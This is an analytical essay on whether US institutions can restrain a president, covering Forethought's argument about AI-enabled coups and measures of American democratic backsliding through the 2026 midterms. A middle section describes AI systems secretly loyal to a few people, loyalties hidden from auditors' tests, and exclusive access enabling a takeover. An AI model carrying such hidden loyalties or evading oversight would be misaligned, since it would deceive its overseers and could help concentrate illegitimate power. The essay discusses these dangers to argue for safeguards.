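Even if every company cooperated, a president would still need soldiers, analysts and clerks to carry out his orders. In August 1991, when hard-line Soviet officials tried to seize power in Moscow, commanders of a KGB special unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days.

US officials have also sometimes checked a president by refusing to cooperate. In March 2004 President Bush renewed part of his secret surveillance program after the Justice Department declined to certify it as legal. The acting attorney general, the director of the FBI and other officials prepared to resign, and Bush changed the program.

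When someone refuses an order, a ruler can often find someone else to carry it out. When President Nixon ordered the firing of the prosecutor investigating him in 1973, the attorney general and his deputy resigned, and the next official in line carried out the order. In Beijing in 1989, General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against protesters, but other commanders obeyed. Refusal works best when many people refuse at once, or when it alerts others, as it did in Nixon's case, where public anger over the firing helped end his presidency.

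The American government has recently made it riskier for its staff to refuse orders. In February 2026 the Office of Personnel Management issued a rule making about 50,000 civil servants in policy jobs easier to fire. The office's director, Scott Kupor, now sits on the Super Intelligence Force.

### What happens if AI replaces them

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that advanced AI could remove the need for all these people. Its premise is that even dictators depend on soldiers, officials and workers, and that this dependence spreads power through a society. If AI could do their jobs, a small group might take control of a country, including an established democracy, without winning many people over. The argument rests on three dangers:

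- **AI loyal to leaders.** Human officials can change their minds, and leaders have to keep earning their support. A government could instead deploy systems that put one person's orders first. This could happen without a plot, for example if a military trained its systems to obey both the law and the head of state but never settled which came first.
- **Hidden loyalties.** An AI system might appear to serve the public while secretly serving a few people. Company leaders are the likeliest culprits, because they control how the systems are made. One compromised system could also pass its loyalty on to later ones.
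- **Exclusive access.** A few executives or officials might keep the strongest systems to themselves. They would then have better advice and technology than the courts, legislators and rival companies that were supposed to stop them.

The dangers reinforce one another, because people with exclusive access would find it easier to create loyal systems and hide what they had done. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar think that the risk is much higher if one AI project is far ahead of the others, and that a successful coup in the leading AI country could give its leaders effective control of the rest of the world. An American lead would therefore make American politics matter more to everyone. Even a foreign government that trusted every current American institution would have to ask how secure they were.

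### How strong the argument is

The argument depends on AI that outperforms top human experts in fields such as strategy and weapons design, and on governments and armies adopting it. The authors acknowledge that robots able to replace soldiers at every task still need significant technical progress. But a president could automate the analysis of intercepted messages or tax records without any robots, so the staff who do that work could stop being a check much earlier than soldiers.

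Armies' desire for reliable and lawful machines could lead officials to test them carefully. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar expect this pressure to help, but think competition with a rival could lead governments to hurry. They also worry that a company well ahead of its overseers could give its models a secret loyalty that the overseers' tests would miss. The Pentagon had a similar fear about Anthropic. In his memo, Michael warned of a "black box controlled by a hostile party" with possible hidden biases. He had no evidence that Anthropic had done this, but a government is right to want protection against the possibility, as are citizens when their government controls the model.

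The argument is less convincing if it assumes that machines will always obey more readily than people. Automation moves the decision to obey from the people who carry out orders to the people who train the model. Suppose an illegal order needs the cooperation of twenty commanders, each with a 90 percent chance of obeying. If they decide independently, the chance that all twenty obey is about 12 percent. Copies of one model would probably all make the same decision, so if the model were as likely to obey as each commander, the order would have a 90 percent chance of success. But a model with a 99 percent chance of refusing would be a better safeguard than the twenty commanders.

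### Safeguards

Forethought recommends that governments buy military AI from several independent companies, so that a hidden loyalty in one company's AI would not give anyone control of everything. No one person should direct enough military systems to stage a coup. Using several suppliers would help against a corrupt company executive, but less against a president, who can move work from a supplier that refuses to one that agrees, as the Pentagon did in February. Several suppliers would restrain a president only if they all had to follow the same legal limits.

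Independent audits could look for hidden loyalties by examining a model, its training data and the code used to train it. The Pentagon and outside cloud companies already test each new Claude model before approving it for military use. But the executive branch would be a poor judge of whether a model was too loyal to it, so the technical staff that Deeks proposes for Congress would be better placed to do the audits.

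Sharing access to the strongest models would let courts, legislators and rival agencies check what a president's or a company's systems were doing. This conflicts with the usual security advice to restrict dangerous models, and in June the US government did restrict Anthropic's models by cutting off foreigners' access. Trusted overseers could have access without a general release, but someone would have to choose the overseers.

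Companies could also train AI to refuse illegitimate orders. In January 2026 Anthropic published a constitution, used to train Claude, that forbids the model to help anyone seize extreme and illegitimate power. Anthropic observes that such seizures have always needed many people's cooperation, and it asks Claude to refuse as one of those "many hands", even if the request comes from Anthropic. Claude should judge legitimacy by whether someone is gaining power through a fair process, whether courts or elections can still check that power, and whether the action is open or secret. Claude may decline to take part, but it should not deceive or sabotage the people overseeing it, as the Pentagon says it fears AI could do.

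Such training is promising because it does not depend on a company monitoring its customers. But the constitution covers only Claude models for general use, so it need not apply to versions that Anthropic builds for the military. A model can also misjudge legitimacy, especially if the person giving the order controls what it knows. And a government that dislikes the refusals can demand a different model. The September ruling makes this easier because it treats restrictions built into a model as a reason to exclude its maker. A law could require military AI to refuse plainly illegal orders, as soldiers already must. The Pentagon could then no longer treat such refusals as an expression of the supplier's politics.

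Such a law would protect foreigners only against orders that American law forbids. A model could refuse to help a president stay in office illegally but still lawfully help him cut off another country's fuel.

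## Elections and the measured decline of American democracy

Elections determine whether Congress passes such a law, and its effect depends on the courts and legislators who would enforce it. The main projects that measure democracy all recorded American decline in 2025. Political scientists call this democratic backsliding, the gradual weakening of democratic institutions by people elected to run them. It undercuts the case made by supporters of American AI leadership, who tend to assume the law will pass and work because the United States is a democracy. In November 2026, American voters gave the opposition both houses of Congress.

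### How V-Dem calculates its score

V-Dem (Varieties of Democracy) is a research project at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden. It asks experts on each country detailed questions, such as how hard the government tries to censor the media. Usually five or more experts answer each question, and a statistical model combines their answers into indices that run from 0 to 1.

The best-known of these, the Liberal Democracy Index, has two parts. The electoral part, *E*, covers fair elections and also freedom of speech and association. The liberal part, *L*, covers the rule of law, civil liberties, and how well courts and the legislature check the executive. V-Dem's codebook combines them as

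0.25*E*^1.585 + 0.25*L* + 0.5*E*^1.585 × *L*.

Because the last term multiplies the two parts, a country with excellent courts and sham elections still scores badly.

The American score fell from 0.75 in 2024 to 0.57 in 2025, which put the country 51st of 179. Only 36 of the 25,464 yearly scores since 1789 show a larger one-year drop. The largest was in the Netherlands in 1940, the year Germany invaded.

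The electoral part fell from 0.84 to 0.74. The formula implies that the liberal part fell from about 0.89 to 0.74, so each part accounts for roughly half the decline. The electoral part fell mainly because V-Dem's experts saw less freedom of expression. Its fall doesn't show that American elections got worse, because the experts score elections only in years that have one, and the 2025 election scores still rest on the 2024 vote.

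V-Dem gives a 68 percent interval of 0.51 to 0.62 for the 2025 score. If the 2024 score was about as uncertain and the errors were independent, the fall was a little more than twice its standard error, so random disagreement among experts probably does not explain it. But the interval would not reveal a mistake that most of the experts shared.

In *Democracy Report 2026*, Nord, Altman and colleagues (2026) describe V-Dem's findings in stronger language than the project's steering committee does. They write that the United States has lost its status as a liberal democracy for the first time in more than 50 years. Congress's power to constrain the president declined most, losing a third of its value and reaching its lowest level in over a century. Verfassungsblog's *Losing Liberal Democracy* (2026) quotes V-Dem's founder, Staffan Lindberg, as saying that Trump did in one year what took Viktor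 Orbán about four in Hungary.

That comparison is about speed, and a fast decline may be easier to reverse. Orbán's party had two-thirds of the seats in parliament and used them to write a new constitution, which Republicans could not do. In the United States, part of the problem was that a Republican Congress chose not to investigate a Republican president, and a Democratic Congress can begin investigations within a few months.

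### Other measures

Bright Line Watch, a group of American political scientists, asks several hundred colleagues to rate American democracy from 0 to 100. The group's *A Partial Democratic Rebound?* (2026) reports that the average fell from 67 in November 2024 to 53 in April 2025, then recovered to 60 by July 2026. The July 2026 rating is about as low as the worst of Trump's first term. The experts had recently rated Mexico at 60, Poland at 63 and Canada at 88.

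Freedom House, an American organization that has rated countries since the 1970s, gives up to four points on each of 25 questions about political rights and civil liberties. In its 2026 report, it lowered the United States from 84 to 81 but still classed it as free.

The three measures can be compared over roughly the same period.

| Measure | Late 2024 | Late 2025 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-Dem Liberal Democracy Index | 0.75 | 0.57 | 24% |
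| Bright Line Watch experts | 67 | 58 | 13% |
| Freedom House | 84 | 81 | 4% |

The scales differ, so the percentages are only a rough guide. Freedom House adds up the answers to its questions, many of which concern things that barely changed, such as whether people can own property. V-Dem multiplies its two parts, so simultaneous declines in both count for more. All three show a decline, but quoting only V-Dem or only Freedom House gives a misleading idea of its size.

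In July, 55 percent of Bright Line Watch's experts thought the United States had free and fair elections with moderate checks on power, while 41 percent thought it had tilted elections and weak checks. The midterms four months later provided better evidence of whether American elections were still fair.

### Do the experts exaggerate?

Andrew Little and Anne Meng argued in *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (2024) that expert ratings may overstate democratic decline around the world. They looked at facts that require less judgment, such as how often ruling parties lose elections, whether leaders evade term limits, and how many journalists governments jail. These measures showed little decline over the previous decade. Little and Meng suggested that experts might have become gloomier, perhaps because they kept reading about backsliding.

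Carl Henrik Knutsen and other V-Dem researchers replied that modern rulers often weaken democracy in ways that such counts miss. For example, a government can put a friend in charge of a television network without jailing any journalists. They also tested V-Dem's data and found little sign that its experts had begun to rate countries more harshly.

Both sides have a point about the world as a whole, but their exchange predates Trump's second term, and Little and Meng did not deny that some countries had declined. In the United States there are many events to count, including Trump's removal of inspectors general and privacy board members. Bright Line Watch also cites an index on the forecasting site Metaculus that tracks 37 possible events that would erode American democracy. Eleven had happened by July 2026. Experts' moods have less effect on such a count, but somebody still has to choose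 the events, and this index does not track improvements.

Political bias is another possible problem, since American political scientists lean heavily to the left. The 12-point drop between November 2024 and February 2025 followed an election that most of them presumably wanted Trump to lose. Bright Line Watch also acknowledges that its experts have a "record of excess pessimism" when they predict events.

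However, two of its findings suggest that party loyalty is not the main explanation. Republicans in the general public rated American democracy at 59 in July, almost the same as the experts' 60, while Democrats rated it at 50. The experts also predicted ratings for 2032 under different winners of the 2028 presidential election: 72 for a Democrat, 67 for a Republican without Trump's endorsement, and 49 for a Republican with it. The 18-point difference between the two Republicans is more than three times the 5-point difference between the Democrat and the Republican without Trump's endorsement. The experts might still be wrong about Trump, but they don't appear to mark down Republicans in general very much.

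The decline is therefore probably real, but its size is uncertain. V-Dem's next scores should be more informative because they will cover the 2026 election.

### The 2026 midterms

On November 3, 2026, Democrats won both houses of Congress. They went from 47 Senate seats to at least 54, and the Associated Press estimated that they won about 255 of the 435 House seats (Mesa, 2026, *What the midterm election results mean for the future of Democrats*).

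They won under conditions that critics thought favored Republicans. CIVICUS's *USA* (2026), published the day before by an international alliance of activist groups, listed aggressive redrawing of districts, federal attempts to restrict voting by mail, and armed agents questioning voters. The government had also not invited international observers.

The effect of the new districts is the easiest of these to estimate. Republicans redrew maps in seven states, aiming to win 15 more seats, but CNN projected that Democrats would keep at least eight of them. Democrats gained at least four from new maps in California and Utah. On those figures, redistricting gave Republicans a net gain of three seats at most. If Democrats had lost all 15, the net gain could have been 11. That could decide an election as close as the one in 2024, when Republicans won the House by 220 seats to 215.

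In October, Trump said he would respect the results "if they're honest elections" (Schneid, 2026, *Trump Casts Doubt on Midterm Election Results*). On election night he told the *New York Times* that he accepted them. Two days later, he demanded that votes for two minor candidates in Alaska's undecided Senate race go to the Republican, and on November 9 he alleged fraud across the country. AFP's *Trump revives election fraud claims after crushing midterm defeat* (2026) notes that he offered no evidence.

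Most Republican politicians did not contest the midterm results. Klawans (2026), in *The midterm rout could be the end of GOP election fraud claims*, quotes a Trump adviser who told CNN that the Democratic victory was "essentially too big to rig". The adviser may have been joking. A narrow defeat would have been a harder test of Republican politicians' willingness to accept a loss.

Republican voters were more suspicious. *Trump initially accepted the midterm results* (Parks, 2026) reports that fewer than half of Republicans considered the elections free and fair. Yet *Broad Satisfaction With 2026 Midterm Election Administration* (Van Green, 2026) found that 81 percent of people who voted for Republican candidates were confident that officials had counted their own vote accurately. Many of them seem to have trusted the part of the election they saw but not the rest.

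Democrats' trust in elections also depended on winning. For its *Survey*, the States United Democracy Center, a group that campaigns to protect elections, questioned the same 1,222 people before and after the vote. The share of Democrats who were confident in American elections rose from 56 to 73 percent, while the share of Republicans with little or no confidence rose from 34 to 39 percent.

The midterms are the best recent evidence that American power limits itself at home, because the president's party lost Congress and he could not overrule the voters. That defeat also meets the kind of test Little and Meng proposed. But V-Dem had mainly recorded a decline in the checks that operate between elections, so a fair vote does not contradict its finding.

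### What the new Congress can do

The new Congress meets in January 2027. If the seat estimates hold, overriding a veto would require votes from about 35 House Republicans and as many as 13 Republican senators. Removing Trump through impeachment would also require a two-thirds vote in the Senate.

Congress is stronger when it only has to withhold something. It can refuse to fund a program or let a power expire, as the House did with the surveillance law in June, and the Senate can reject the president's nominees for judgeships and senior offices. Dorf (2026), in *What Can Congressional Democrats Accomplish While Trump Has a Veto?*, explains that some budget bills need only a simple majority in the Senate, where opponents can usually block a bill that has fewer than 60 votes. Trump could still veto these bills but would risk a government shutdown. The Senate's rules may not allow Democrats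 to use such a bill to restrict money for the Iran war unless they abolish the 60-vote requirement.

Congress's power to withhold money would be less useful against a president who relied on AI companies. Private investors pay for most of the data centers, so the strongest models would exist whatever Congress did with the budget. Congress could refuse to pay for the government's use of them, but a company that wanted the president's favor could offer its services almost free.

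Hearings can reveal facts, but the administration can resist them. Congress can hold an official in contempt for refusing to testify, but Trump's Justice Department would decide whether to prosecute, and Trump could pardon the official. Dorf points out that the Senate's lawyers can go to court themselves to enforce a subpoena against a private person, but not against an official acting in an official capacity. The Senate might therefore find it easier to question the head of a frontier lab than the defense secretary who uses the lab's models. It is less clear whether the House can sue to enforce its subpoenas.

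Congress can probably also sue when a president takes a power that the Constitution gives to Congress, for example by spending money without its approval. Dorf thinks it cannot sue merely because a president is breaking a statute. The law on military AI discussed in the previous section would be a statute, so Congress might have to rely on somebody else to sue if a president broke it.

*In Wake of Democrats' Midterm Victory* (Shepard, Daniller and Van Green, 2026) found that 8 in 10 Americans thought Trump would fail to get his programs through the new Congress. That would not stop him from using powers he already has, and most of the actions that hurt foreigners in 2026 required no new law.

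### Why should democracies lead in AI?

The proposal Amodei and others put to the G7 in June rests partly on the idea that democracies deserve to lead in AI because they are democracies. This could mean that a democratic government answers to its own people, that it behaves better toward other countries, or that others have more reason to trust it.

The evidence best supports the version of the argument that relies on accountability at home. Americans could vote against a government that misused AI, and in November they showed that they can still take Congress away from a president's party. Chinese citizens have no comparable power, and Nord and colleagues put China among the least democratic countries. V-Dem's finding weakens this version but doesn't refute it. National elections come every two years, so a government with a 12-to-24-month AI lead could use it between elections. During that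 time, people would depend on the legislators, courts and journalists that V-Dem's experts thought had grown weaker.

The claim about trust has fared worse. Ikenberry's argument that foreigners can trust an open political system depends on a Congress that investigates and a press that publishes, the areas where V-Dem recorded the largest declines. Changes of government also make American promises less dependable, even when elections are fair. Foreign opinion has moved against the United States, and China is now ahead in Pew's surveys.

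Fifty countries score higher than the United States on V-Dem's index, with Denmark, Sweden and Norway among those at the top, which raises the question of why the United States should lead. None of these three could build a leading AI model alone, so they could not realistically replace it. But if democracy is the qualification for power over AI, they have a good claim to a share in the decisions, and they would not get one in a coalition where Washington decides alone. Amodei's coalition would require members to reject AI-powered repression at home. Any judgment of whether the United States had met that condition would face the same dispute over measurement, and Washington could dismiss an unwelcome score as the opinion of biased professors.

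The measured decline has least bearing on whether democracies behave well abroad. Most studies find that democracies almost never fight one another, but that they fight other kinds of states about as often as autocracies do. This should reassure democracies such as Canada and Denmark more than it reassures Cuba. American conduct abroad has not closely tracked the quality of American democracy. The United States paid for the Marshall Plan when Southern states still kept most Black citizens from voting, and it invaded Iraq when V-Dem rated its democracy much higher than it does now. Foreigners could therefore infer little about how Washington would treat them if the score returned to 0.75.

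Americans are about 4 percent of the world's population, so even a perfect American democracy would leave 96 percent of the people affected by an AI hegemony without a vote. A government that served its voters faithfully would adopt a policy that brought each American $100 and cost each person elsewhere $20. With about 340 million Americans and 7.9 billion other people, Americans would gain $34 billion and everyone else would lose $158 billion.

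Voters do care about foreigners to some extent, and they can also protect them by accident. Mesa names the war with Iran as one cause of the Democratic victory, along with high prices. Seven in ten Americans had told pollsters that gasoline was unaffordable. Votes against the war may help Iranians even if people cast them because of fuel prices. Cubans also had a fuel shortage, but it did not raise American prices, so voters had no similar motive to help them.

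Ancient Athens is the classic case of a democracy that ruled others. In 427 BC its assembly voted to kill all the men of Mytilene, a city that had rebelled, and to enslave the women and children. A ship left with the order, but the next day the citizens reversed their decision in a second vote and sent another ship, which arrived just in time to stop the killings. According to the historian Thucydides, the first crew had rowed slowly because it disliked its orders. Eleven years later the Athenians captured the island of Melos, killed the men and enslaved the women and children.
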